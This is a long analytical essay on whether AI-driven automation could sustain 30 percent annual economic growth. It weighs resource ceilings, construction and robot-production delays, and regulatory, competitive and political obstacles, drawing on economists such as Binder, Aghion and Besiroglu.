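People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, roughly a tenth of what rain and rivers renew. If withdrawals grew with the economy at 30 percent a year, they would reach the full renewable supply in about nine years. But water scarcity, like lower-grade copper ore, would mostly increase the demand for energy. Desalinating seawater takes only about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so replacing everything people withdraw today would need 1.6 terawatts, or 8 percent of present energy use.

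### The post-growth view

Ecological economists think the economy is already too large for the planet, so they consider it a mistake to start by asking how many more times it could double. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, Daniel O'Neill and colleagues point out that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are limits scientists have proposed for processes such as climate change, freshwater use and nutrient pollution. Crossing these limits raises the risk of lasting damage to the Earth's life-support systems. O'Neill and colleagues are post-growth economists, who want rich countries to stop pursuing higher GDP and aim instead to meet everyone's needs within those boundaries.

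One future they plot is based on Aschenbrenner's forecast. World output per person grows by 2.07 percent a year until the end of 2026, by 15 percent in 2027 and by 30 percent a year after that. By 2050 it would be about 500 times its 2024 level. They say the result could be catastrophic for the environment, because any efficiency gains would probably be small next to such an increase.

They don't calculate the energy this would take, but the earlier figures allow an estimate. If energy use rose in proportion to output and population stayed constant, it would reach about 10,000 terawatts by 2050, or 8 percent of absorbed sunlight, which would eventually make the planet uninhabitable for most people. If each doubling of output took 60 percent more energy, as in the past 75 years, energy use would rise 68-fold, and waste heat alone would cause a little over 2 °C of warming. Their warning therefore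 holds even if the economy decouples from energy use as well as it did before.

To limit rebounds, O'Neill and colleagues propose legal caps on energy and material use, including the energy use of data centres, and taxes that charge companies for environmental damage.

The boundaries are a strong reason not to want 30 percent growth of the present kind, but weaker evidence that it couldn't happen, because the world economy has kept growing while crossing them. They would limit growth only if the damage reduced output or if governments enforced the boundaries. Murphy discusses the first possibility using *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report whose computer models mostly ended in collapse before 2100. The modeled economies overshot their limits because the effects of pollution and depletion arrived decades after their causes. Faster growth would make such an overshoot larger. With a delay of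 20 years, an economy growing by 3 percent a year would be 1.8 times its original size when the damage appeared, and one growing by 30 percent a year would be 190 times its original size.

### High ceilings and industry in space

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output could grow at least a hundredfold before energy or land ran short. They think this permits explosive growth if full automation takes 20 years or less. A hundredfold increase spread evenly over 20 years is only 26 percent a year, so reaching 30 percent would require a period under 18 years or uneven growth. Their estimate of the energy supply is too cautious, because they double human energy use and put available sunlight at 44,000 terawatts, about a quarter of what reaches the Earth. But they leave out waste heat, which would become dangerous long before people used all the sunlight.

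They also estimate the risk from limits that nobody has thought of. Since the farming era, growth has sped up about 30-fold and run into one new obstacle, slow population growth. From this record, they use a simple statistical rule to calculate a 40 percent chance that another obstacle appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. They settle on a lower figure, mainly because machine workers could multiply fast enough to produce a burst of growth anyway, but a single past obstacle is very little evidence for either figure.

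Another reply is that industry could move off the planet. Heat released in orbit doesn't warm the Earth, and only a tiny part of the Sun's light reaches us. Nachtrieb and Smith call collecting solar power in space the obvious next step if AI's energy demand keeps growing. They report that companies are planning data centres in orbit, and that SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of them. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that waste heat might push a civilisation to spread out. In theory, moving off the planet adds more time than any other option, since energy use growing at 30 percent a year would take another 82 years to go from all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to the Sun's whole output.

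Computing suits this plan well because only data has to return to Earth, but people would have to build a huge amount of equipment quickly. After about 16 years of proportional growth, waste heat would reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, and the next year's growth would need another 360 terawatts, 18 times all the power people use today. At 20 percent efficiency, that would take 1.3 million square kilometres of new solar panels in one year, an area the size of Peru. Even at one kilogram per square metre, the panels would weigh 1.3 billion tonnes, while rockets now lift a few thousand tonnes a year. Machines in space would also need large radiators, because in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiation.

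Factories on the Moon or the asteroids could avoid most of the launches. They would have to operate on a huge scale within about 15 years of the start of explosive growth, or later if energy use grew more slowly than output. That seems possible only if machines can build nearly everything there without supplies from Earth.

Energy use also doesn't have to keep growing for a civilisation to last. Haqq-Misra and colleagues compare ten imagined futures for humanity a thousand years from now. In nine of them, people use at most 33 times as much energy as today, and in two of those nine, less than today. Energy use growing by 30 percent a year would pass 33 times today's level in under 14 years.

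### Years of growth under each ceiling

The table shows how long output can grow by 30 percent a year before resource use reaches each ceiling, first if resource use grows just as fast and then if it grows by only 10 percent a year.

| Ceiling | Years if use rises 30 percent a year | Years if use rises 10 percent a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renewable fresh water | 9 | 24 |
| Copper that geologists know of or expect to find | 15 | 32 |
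| Waste heat at 1 percent of absorbed sunlight | 16 | 43 |
| Buildings on all habitable land | 16 | 44 |
| Solar panels on all land, at 20 percent efficiency | 22 | 61 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 33 | 91 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | 35 | 98 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 117 | 321 |

Water and copper would limit growth first, but people can replace or recycle both by using more energy. Waste heat is probably the most important limit, because there is no way around it on Earth. It would allow about 16 years of 30 percent growth if energy use kept pace with output, and 23 years if energy use kept rising more slowly than output, as it has so far. Growth for 40 years would require energy savings far beyond any the world has achieved, or moving most industry off the planet. After a century of 30 percent growth, with energy use rising in step, people would need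 about 1 percent of the Sun's total output, some 40 million times what the Earth absorbs.

None of these ceilings rules out a decade of 30 percent growth, provided that people can desalinate enough water. They limit the economy's size, and today's economy is still small next to most of them. Whether anyone could build the power plants, mines and factories that quickly is a separate question.

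## How fast power plants, mines and factories can be built

The planet has room for a decade or more of 30 percent growth, but people would have to build fast enough to use it. An economy growing at that rate doubles every 2.6 years. Unless people learn to get more out of each machine and building, the stock of most machines and buildings has to double too, and builders also have to replace whatever wears out. If 5 percent wears out each year, they have to install about 1.2 times today's stock within 2.6 years.

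The world's power plants had a total capacity of about 9,600 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Capacity had grown by roughly 630 gigawatts that year, or 7 percent. Growth of 30 percent would have required more than four times as much new capacity.

### What a delay does to growth

The reinvestment formula *g* = *sA* − δ assumes that a machine starts work the moment someone pays for it. Suppose it starts *T* years later instead. The machines that start today then come from savings made *T* years ago, when output was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gT*), so the formula becomes

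*g* = *sA* e^(−*gT*) − δ

Here *g* is a continuously compounded rate, so growth of 30 percent a year means *g* is 0.262. In the table, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and *sA* is 0.5, as it would be if people saved 40 percent of output and each dollar of capital produced $1.25 of output a year.

| Delay *T* | Continuous growth rate | Growth per year | *sA* needed for 30 percent a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
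| None | 0.45 | 57% | 0.31 |
| 1 year | 0.31 | 37% | 0.41 |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 5 years | 0.17 | 18% | 1.16 |
| 10 years | 0.11 | 12% | 4.3 |

A two-year delay is enough to bring this economy just below the threshold. To keep growing at 30 percent a year, it needs *sA* to be 30 percent higher for each extra year of delay.

The formula already allows for firms starting the next factory before the last one opens. Growth still slows because unfinished factories tie up capital without producing anything. At 30 percent growth and a two-year delay, unfinished projects would be worth 82 percent as much as the capital in use, compared with 16 percent at 3 percent growth.

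Long delays also reduce the extra growth that better technology brings. With no delay, doubling *sA* from 0.5 to 1 would raise growth from 57 to 159 percent a year. With a five-year delay, the same doubling would raise growth only from 18 to 28 percent.

But *T* is shorter than the construction time. Builders add materials gradually, so the average part of a factory sits idle for about half the construction time. A power station that takes four years to build therefore has a *T* of about two years.

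### Why Erdil and Besiroglu dismiss delays

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that investment delays can be "safely ignored", although in their own formula a delay of a little over three years cuts growth from 30 to 19 percent. They assume that nothing wears out, and that part of each investment starts working immediately while the rest follows gradually. This gradual start fits a fleet of delivery vans, which earns money from the first van, better than a power station, which earns nothing until it is finished. It also slows growth less than a delay in which nothing works until the whole project is finished. With the same *sA* and wear as in the table, growth would be 31 percent a year with an average gradual delay of two years and 22 percent with five.

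The larger difference is that losing a third of the growth rate is minor next to their uncertainty about saving and about how much output capital yields, but it can decide whether growth reaches 30 percent.

They also seem to have inverted a number. They say only delays much longer than 18 months matter, because a dollar of capital yields two thirds of a dollar a year. But in their main calculation it yields about $1.50 a year, the reciprocal of two thirds. With that figure, the benchmark for delays would be eight months instead of 18.

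Building faster also costs more, which the delay formula leaves out. In one example from the *GATE* documentation, an economy that invests as much in a year as its existing capital stock is worth wastes about 70 percent of the investment, though that figure is an assumption.

### How long things take now

Some factories have been built quickly. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, report that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. They expect new robot factories to take six to nine months in China if money isn't a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Western firms could save time by converting old plants. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a factory in Louisville to electric cars.

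Other parts of the economy are slower. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) found that chip factories took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. According to the International Energy Agency, data centres take two to three years to build, and new mines take 16.5 years from discovery to first production. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that buyers of large transformers waited 128 weeks. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection almost five years earlier.

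| Project | Usual time | How much an economy growing 30 percent a year expands meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary factory | 1–2 years | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| Chip factory | 1.9 years | 1.6 times |
| Data centre | 2–3 years | 1.7 to 2.2 times |
| Large transformer | 2.5 years | 1.9 times |
| American grid connection | 5 years | 3.7 times |
| Mine | 16.5 years | 76 times |

Using these times as *T* in the formula would exaggerate the problem. Most of a mine's 16.5 years goes into exploration, studies and permits, and most of the money is spent in the last few years, so little capital sits idle. The bigger difficulty is that someone must start looking for copper long before the economy needs it, and must guess how much an economy 76 times as large would use.

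Buyers wait for transformers mostly because other orders are ahead of theirs. Damon Binder, whose estimate of yearly doubling relies on data about American industry, leaves such backlogs out of his growth calculations because more transformer factories would shorten them. That is right for an economy that has been growing quickly for years, since its transformer industry would have grown too, but it is less helpful for the first few years, before those factories exist.

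### Solar panels and the energy to make them

Solar panels are quick to install, but making them takes energy. A panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. Binder puts this at about a year for today's silicon panels in large solar farms. An economy that ran entirely on such panels and grew 30 percent a year would use about 26 percent of its energy to make more panels.

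Counting everything else the solar industry uses, Binder calculates an energy payback time of 1.6 years. Growing 30 percent a year would then take 41 percent of the energy supply. If all the energy went into making more panels, the supply could grow by at most 90 percent a year. Energy payback therefore allows growth of 30 percent, but it would leave considerably less energy for the rest of the economy.

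Solar panels could generate the energy used to make them much sooner if people stopped building them to last 25 years. Binder sketches a system designed for one year of service, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, that would do this in about ten days. It uses thin solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, so it is better evidence of what physics allows than of what anyone could build soon.

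### The memory chip shortage of 2026

One reader of Binder's series suggested memory chips as an example of what happens when demand grows faster than factories can be built. AI data centres now need so much memory that too little is left for phones and computers, and prices have risen.

Chipmakers can't relieve the memory shortage within months, because a new factory takes about two years to build. Until then, more memory for AI means less for everyone else, so some growth in data centres comes at the expense of other products. The shortage hasn't stopped the AI industry from growing, and Nvidia's revenue doubled in the same year. Construction time only partly explains the shortage. Memory makers also lost a great deal of money in a glut in 2023, which gave them reason to expand cautiously. An industry confident of 30 percent growth would start building earlier, but it would risk another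 glut if the forecast was wrong.

### Factories that build factories

The case for much faster building again assumes that robots replace human labour, so factories could make both the equipment and the robot workers for more factories.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) how fast such an industry might grow. Power plants and advanced factories take one to three years to build, not counting the time to get permits. They suppose that automated factories can copy themselves in two years and that three quarters of them build more factories. The number of factories is then multiplied by 1.75 every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. That is growth of 32 percent a year, just above the 30 percent threshold. If 5 percent of the factories wore out each year, growth would fall to about 26 percent.

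Their second estimate is much faster. A robot could work almost around the clock, about five times as many hours as an employee. If it replaced workers who each earn $50,000 a year, it would bring in $250,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could then buy another.

The calculation depends on what human labour costs while it is scarce. If robots became so common that a year of a robot's work sold for $50,000 instead of $250,000, a robot would take four years to pay for itself. The stock of robots would then grow by less than 30 percent a year, even if owners reinvested everything. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to get cheaper too. If costs fell by 20 percent with every doubling of cumulative production, as they did for solar panels, robots would be about 97.5 percent cheaper by the time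 factories made a billion a year.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories using present physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. In the third, much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base the last estimate on how costs have fallen with experience and on how fast small organisms multiply.

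Robots must also be built faster than they wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) divides the number of robots that each existing robot adds per year by the share that retires each year. The number of robots grows only if this ratio is above 1. If a fifth of all robots retire each year, every hundred must build 20 a year to keep their number steady, and 46 to grow by 30 percent a year. The ratio can fall as robots multiply, for instance because parts run short, and their number then levels off.

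### Yearly doubling, step by step

Binder derives his estimate in the first part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses official tables that show what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each needs and how quickly it wears out. Making steel takes ore and electricity, making machines takes steel, and building a steelworks takes machines. From these links he calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it put all its output into making more of itself. He then adds one cost at a time:

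| Assumptions, each added to those above | Growth per year with factories run as they are today | Growth per year running around the clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour is free | 84% | 134% |
| Firms pay for robots and computers | 75% | 120% |
| Mining and energy cost more | 67% | 101% |
| Equipment waits 1 month, buildings wait 6 | 57% | 80% |
| People consume part of output | 26% | 38% |

In the last row, growth stays below 30 percent if factories run as they do today, and would reach about 35 percent if they left no machines idle during their present hours. Automated factories would probably run around the clock, so 38 percent is the better estimate. But the assumed delays are optimistic, because an average wait of six months means that a building takes about a year to complete. If the waits were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, round-the-clock growth would fall to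 about 26 percent a year after consumption, even without the higher mining and energy costs.

The energy costs look too low as well. The table assumes that switching away from fossil fuels would slow growth only a little, but Binder's own estimates of the slowdown are much larger. An economy running around the clock on solar panels and batteries could grow by 57 percent a year before accounting for any delays or consumption, and a nuclear one by 65 percent. If people consumed as in the last row, the solar economy would again grow by about 26 percent. The solar figures also assume four hours of battery storage, and Binder has agreed with a reader that this isn't enough.

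However, the table assumes that factories keep using methods designed for human workers. Binder estimates in the third part that better use of existing technology could let the economy double every four to eight months if people reinvested everything. Automated firms wouldn't need offices, canteens or vehicles with cabs. With labour so cheap, they could also use fewer machines for each worker, as a steel mill did in 1947, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. The saving on offices is fairly certain, but it is much less certain how cheaply engineers could build short-lived machines.

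In a comment on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo objects that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems fair, because the tables show what industry could do if every worker were automated and investment were directed to the right places, and neither assumption comes from the data.

### The first doubling is slower

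Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to start growing this fast immediately. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates how long the shift toward making machines would take if people kept consuming at least as much as they do now. He measures the economy's size by its energy output, because everything needs energy and power is slow to expand. Machine building could double in months because it starts as a small share of the economy.

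If people saved half of output and new equipment took half a year to start work, energy output would double in the first 4.3 years after full automation and again in the next 2.3. Growth would average 17 percent a year during the first doubling and 35 percent during the second. If people saved 30 percent, close to the world's present rate of about 27 percent, the first doubling would take 5.3 years and the second 3.2, so growth would average only 24 percent a year even during the second doubling. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, since most of them are houses or make things people need.

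These calculations start with robots that can already do every job. The world first has to build them, and present production is uneven:

| Type of robot | Number made in 2025 | Yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 300% |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 130% |
| Drones | 16 million | 29% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 22% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 9% |

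The figures come from Denain and Rivière, who warn that most buyers of humanoids want them for research or publicity. Robotic arms, which have done useful factory work for decades, have the slowest growth.

A sudden rise in demand could change that. During the Second World War, growth in American fighter plane production rose from 25 percent a year to 180 percent. Synthetic rubber production grew more than fourfold a year, though building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. If capable robots caused a similar rush at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Ten million robots working around the clock would work as many hours as about 42 million people, a little over 1 percent of the world's workforce. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build other robots, which would speed up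 production more in later years than in the first few.

### Parts, chips and experiments

Robot production can grow only as fast as the supply of its slowest-growing part. For humanoids, Denain and Rivière identify that part as the precision gears that let small motors move heavy limbs. Factories make about three million of one important kind each year, and a humanoid needs six, so present capacity would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year if every gear went to them. These gears don't need to be made as precisely as chips, and with enough demand production might rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030, so this bottleneck looks temporary.

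Chip production may be harder to expand. In the discussion of Binder's first part, a reader argues that advanced chips could limit the whole expansion because making them is very complex and slow to scale up. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for long waits by building more chip factories. He admits that he hasn't investigated the question in detail and that the problem might not show up in his data, which group chips into a larger industry. A small share of spending is also weak evidence that chips won't limit growth if nothing can replace them. The United States imports most of its advanced chips, so American industry data may be a poor guide to what it takes to make them. Another reader points out that production of older kinds of chips would be much easier to scale up, which would help if robots could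 run on them.

Machines that make most of their own parts still need people to supply the rest, so a fully automated industry could outgrow its human suppliers only after robots had learned to make every essential part, including chipmaking tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people would have to help build the first advanced robots, so they expect a fairly gradual start.

Some steps take time no matter how many robots are available. Concrete has to harden, and new chip factories have to be adjusted for a while before most of their chips work. Binder's estimates include such steps. Most take days, weeks or months, so these delays alone don't rule out 30 percent growth.

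Experiments could take longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields such as drug development and particle physics, where researchers have to wait for results. AI systems could run more experiments in parallel, choose them more carefully and replace some with simulations. But if many experiments had to run one after another, extra researchers would soon have little to do. In a version of their model that Phil Trammell suggested, ten million times as much research effort raises technology growth from 1.5 percent a year to only about 20 percent, even if ideas never get harder to find. Economic growth of 30 percent a year would then also require more machines and factories, many of which people already know how to build.

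## Regulation, competition and human adjustment

Most of the growth calculations so far assume that firms are free to build whatever they can afford and to give any job to a machine. In practice, governments, courts, voters and managers would decide how quickly that happened. Aghion's recent work is largely about these institutions, which worry him more than the technology does.

### Aghion's ten-year estimates

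In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use two methods to estimate what AI will add to productivity growth over a decade. The simpler one compares AI with earlier technologies. As electricity spread through European industry, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932. Information technology raised American growth from 1.4 to 2.2 percent a year between 1996 and 2007. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

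Their other method, which they take from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, multiplies four numbers:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of that work in which using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved where firms use AI | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of that work | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

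That comes to 0.07 percentage points a year for Acemoglu and 0.68 for Aghion and Bunel. The 0.68 is the product of the inputs Aghion and Bunel prefer, though they call it their median. Other published inputs give results from 0.07 to 1.24.

The second row shows most clearly why the two estimates differ. Both start from a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs, using AI would be profitable in only 23 percent of the tasks it could affect. Acemoglu keeps that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing gets 22 percent cheaper every year, which raises the share to about half. Their assumption seems better, since the cost of AI is unlikely to stay constant for ten years.

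Neither estimate can be used to judge whether 30 percent growth is possible. Even if AI could do all work, were always profitable to use, and cut labour costs to zero, the formula would give only 57 percent over ten years, or 5.7 points a year. It approximates the effect of small changes and leaves out the reinvestment and automated research that produce explosive growth in other models.

Aghion and Bunel also expect the gain from automating tasks to be temporary, with growth returning to its old rate once the whole economy has adopted AI. An extra 0.68 percentage points of productivity growth a year for ten years would leave productivity about 7 percent higher. An economy growing 30 percent a year would grow that much in about three months.

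The newer figure of 1.08 points includes a second effect. According to 陈, Aghion called 0.68 a lower bound at the September 2026 conference and added at least 0.4 points for the new ideas that AI helps people find. He and Bunel had left that effect out because it was hard to measure, though they expected it to raise growth permanently. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, Aghion says that AI makes ideas easier to find by speeding up the combination of existing knowledge. That is more optimistic than his 2017 chapter, which left the question open. But 1.08 is still a ten-year forecast, based on roughly the kinds of AI that firms use now.

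Acemoglu still holds roughly the same view. In June 2026 he put the total productivity gain over a decade at about 0.55 percent, with firms automating about 5 percent of tasks (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He also said that very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near. Fisher and Severini point out that he deliberately limited his analysis to ten years. His low estimate therefore depends mostly on how soon he expects capable machines to arrive, and someone could accept it and still expect explosive growth once they do.

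### Why the IT boom faded

Aghion's forecast comes with a condition, which he bases on American experience. Between 1996 and 2005, information technology raised productivity growth, and the companies that used it best grew very large. The entry rate of new firms began to fall around 2000, and productivity growth then slowed. Aghion and Bunel put it at only 1 percent a year from 2008 to 2017, lower than before the boom.

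Aghion blames weak competition policy. In *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion reveals the key to GDP growth*, an interview with Partridge, he says that the leading firms helped growth at first but later discouraged newcomers, partly by buying other companies. In his 2017 model of creative destruction, the risk was that successors might arrive too soon for inventors to profit, but he is now concerned that successors won't arrive at all.

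AI might repeat this history faster. Aghion and Bunel note that the big technology firms were still growing up during the IT boom, but already dominate the supply of data and computing power for AI. In the September talk, Aghion warned that weak competition could hinder AI innovation, according to Caixin's *2025年诺奖得主阿吉翁：警惕市场竞争不足阻碍AI创新* (2026). He wants regulators to judge mergers by their effect on future innovation as well as on market share. He also wants them to make dominant firms share data, and to break up those that refuse. But he warns against too much regulation, because established companies cope with it better than new ones. In November 2026 he urged the European Union to encourage new AI companies and relax its limits on state aid, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026).

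Market power may not have ended the IT boom. Aghion and Bunel mention two other explanations: statisticians may have missed some of the later gains, or the later inventions may have mostly improved entertainment. Productivity growth also fell by only 1.2 percentage points after the boom, so even if weak competition caused the whole drop, a similar loss would hardly matter to an economy growing 30 percent a year.

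Competition would matter more if machine workers became the main input to production. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, growth is proportional to the price of a machine worker raised to the power −0.7. If a few companies controlled the supply and charged twice their cost for each machine worker, growth would fall from 30 percent a year to about 18 percent, assuming their owners consumed the extra profit. Growth would fall by less if they reinvested it.

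### Permits, licences and liability

In 2023, Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, made a broader institutional case against expecting explosive growth. In *The Great Inflection*, he and Besiroglu debate what would happen if AI could do most or all of the work that people do. They define explosive growth as growth at ten times the rate of the past century for at least a decade. Besiroglu puts the chance of it at 65 percent, and Clancy puts it at 10 to 20 percent.

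Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", many of them legal. In the United States, carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, and builders need planning permission and environmental studies. New drugs have to pass clinical trials. Doctors, lawyers, accountants, plumbers and beauticians need licences. Clancy thinks legislators would eventually adapt these rules to advanced AI, but that democracies would take a long time.

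He doesn't claim that any one of these obstacles could prevent explosive growth. Different obstacles would hold back different industries, and the Baumol effect would shift spending towards whatever the law still protected. About a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If their jobs earn a fifth of all income, the law keeps machines out of those jobs, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, then the task model's ceiling formula implies that output can rise at most fivefold, which would take about six years at 30 percent growth.

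But licensing rules usually restrict who may take responsibility for the work, and place few limits on the tools they use. If each doctor could treat ten times as many patients by supervising machines, the ceiling would also rise tenfold, which would allow almost nine more years of growth at 30 percent. How long such growth could last would therefore depend heavily on the details of each rule.

As with mines, waiting for a permit ties up little money, but companies have to apply long before the economy needs the project. AI could help officials read applications in minutes, but it couldn't shorten a public consultation whose length is set by law or an appeal that a judge has to hear.

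Liability could also slow the adoption of robots. When a machine injures someone, a court has to decide whether the owner, the manufacturer or the software company pays. Insurers set their prices from past claims, and a robot redesigned every few months has almost no claims history. Firms might still use it where accidents would cost little, such as in an empty warehouse, but wait much longer to use it in hospitals or on public roads.

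### Slow adoption by organisations

Even where the law allows a new technology, organisations may take decades to use it well. Aghion and Bunel describe how early factories ran all their machines from one long shaft, turned by water and later by steam. When owners bought electric motors, they at first kept the shaft. The large gains came only in the 1910s, about thirty years after the technology appeared, when each machine got its own small motor and managers could arrange the factory floor around the work.

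Whether growth is explosive depends largely on how long such a delay lasts. Suppose AI eventually multiplies output by ten. If firms adopt it evenly over thirty years, growth averages 8 percent a year. To reach 30 percent, they would have to finish adopting it in less than nine years.

Besiroglu argues that adoption would be faster this time. Past machines automated small parts of a job, so firms had to reorganise everything around them. An AI system that can do everything a person can could take over the whole job as it stands. This is plausible for work already done on a computer, where a manager could give the system the same instructions as a new employee. However, the fastest growth in Binder's calculations requires factories without offices or human working hours, which means a much larger reorganisation than electricity required.

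New companies could skip the reorganisation by designing themselves around AI from the start. They would have to take business from older firms, so Aghion's point about market entry also matters here. If incumbents can keep newcomers out, the economy has to wait for incumbents to reorganise.

### People who expect to lose

Resistance has started while AI is still a small part of the economy. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, from Political Wire (November 2026), reports that opponents of the data centres won almost all of the votes. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026) reports that they objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and that the industry won only one vote, in Harwood, North Dakota.

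A few dozen local defeats won't stop an industry that can build elsewhere, but an economy growing 30 percent a year would need new power lines, mines and factories in far more places. People near a site bear most of the nuisance and receive little of the gain, so there is no obvious reason for the next town to vote differently.

National law could go much further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and other systems that show warning signs listed in the bill, and pause the development of advanced AI. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would directly block the feedback loop of software improving itself.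 Congress has passed neither.

Job losses could produce stronger opposition than construction does. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that revolutions had followed wherever 30 or 40 percent of new graduates had been unable to find work. That is too sweeping, since youth unemployment in Greece and Spain passed 50 percent after 2010 without a revolution. But both countries saw mass protests and new parties, and a government under that kind of pressure might well restrict machine labour.

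Aghion favors the Danish system, in which employers can dismiss people easily and the state pays the unemployed up to 90 percent of their former wages for two years while it retrains them. He expects AI to create jobs as well as destroy them. His team compared French firms that used AI between 2018 and 2020 with similar firms that didn't, and found that employment grew at the firms that used it. That is useful evidence about the AI of those years, but explosive growth depends on machines that can do every job, including the ones people retrain for. Retraining would also have to keep up with an economy that, at 30 percent a year, would grow 69 percent during a two-year course.

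Compensation would quickly become affordable, however. Labour earns about 65 percent of income in American business. If half of all workers lost their jobs and received 90 percent of their old wages, the payments would come to about 29 percent of output at first. After three years of 30 percent growth, they would be only 13 percent. But governments might be unable or unwilling to tax the new income.

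There is little agreement on how to share the gains. In a large American survey, 72 percent of economists supported retraining, but only 37 percent supported a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and 14 percent a guaranteed job. Among the public, 48 percent supported a basic income and 57 percent a guaranteed job. Of the three policies, retraining would help least if there were no jobs left for humans.

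### Contracts and property at 30 percent

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), doubts that present institutions could survive growth at even a fraction of this pace. In FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he accepts that AI will greatly speed up science and the economy, but expects the acceleration to be temporary and growth to stay well below 30 percent. Growth that overcame every regulatory obstacle, he says, would involve "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime. Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast therefore implies a political upheaval too.

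They point to China, which grew around 10 percent a year for decades. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base, and that a passenger can survive a car going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be deadly. The comparison isn't quite right, because much of the strain on institutions depends on the percentage increase. A planning office has trouble when applications double and its staff doesn't, whether the country is rich or poor. China's low base did help in one way, because China could copy building codes, company law and banking rules that already worked elsewhere, while nobody has yet written the rules for an economy run by machines.

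Growth wouldn't always require overriding property rights, since developers could pay owners to sell. In an economy that doubles every 2.6 years, buying out a homeowner at three times the market price might cost less than a few months of delay. But some owners refuse to sell at any price, and a state that wanted to build quickly would be tempted to take their land.

Financial contracts might fail sooner. In the reinvestment model, a new machine's annual return is at least equal to the growth rate, so lenders would want about 30 percent interest or more. A bank's existing 30-year loan at 6 percent would then be worth about a quarter of its face value. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 partly because American interest rates had risen by about four and a half percentage points. Governments could draw on a rapidly growing economy to rescue the banks and pension funds, but they might have only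 months to do it.

Hammond also thinks the growth models' results depend on an unrealistically exact assumption, because growth eventually fades if output rises even slightly less than in proportion to capital. This is a serious problem for endless growth but a minor one over a single decade. Suppose capital initially grows by 30 percent a year, after allowing for the 5 percent that wears out, and each doubling of capital raises output by 93 percent instead of 100. After ten years capital would still be growing by about 26 percent a year.

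Hammond's argument about consumers is harder to dismiss. Machines can replace workers, but people still have to want what the machines make. If owners spent all their income on more machines, Hammond says, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty housing developments. This doesn't happen in the usual growth calculations because consumption grows as fast as output. But then people have to consume 30 percent more every year, and if machines earn most of the income, that spending has to come from either a small group of owners or everyone who receives a share through taxes and benefits. Rich people already have more cars than they can drive, so redistribution might be necessary for such growth to continue, as well as for people to accept it.

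### Why governments might give way

Davidson and Besiroglu both answer the institutional argument by pointing to the size of the potential gains. A year of growth at 30 percent would add about $35 trillion to world output. Besiroglu thinks a gain this large would create unusually strong pressure to remove rules or get round them. He admits that regulation has slowed nuclear energy and human genetic modification, but he thinks the potential gains from AI are much larger.

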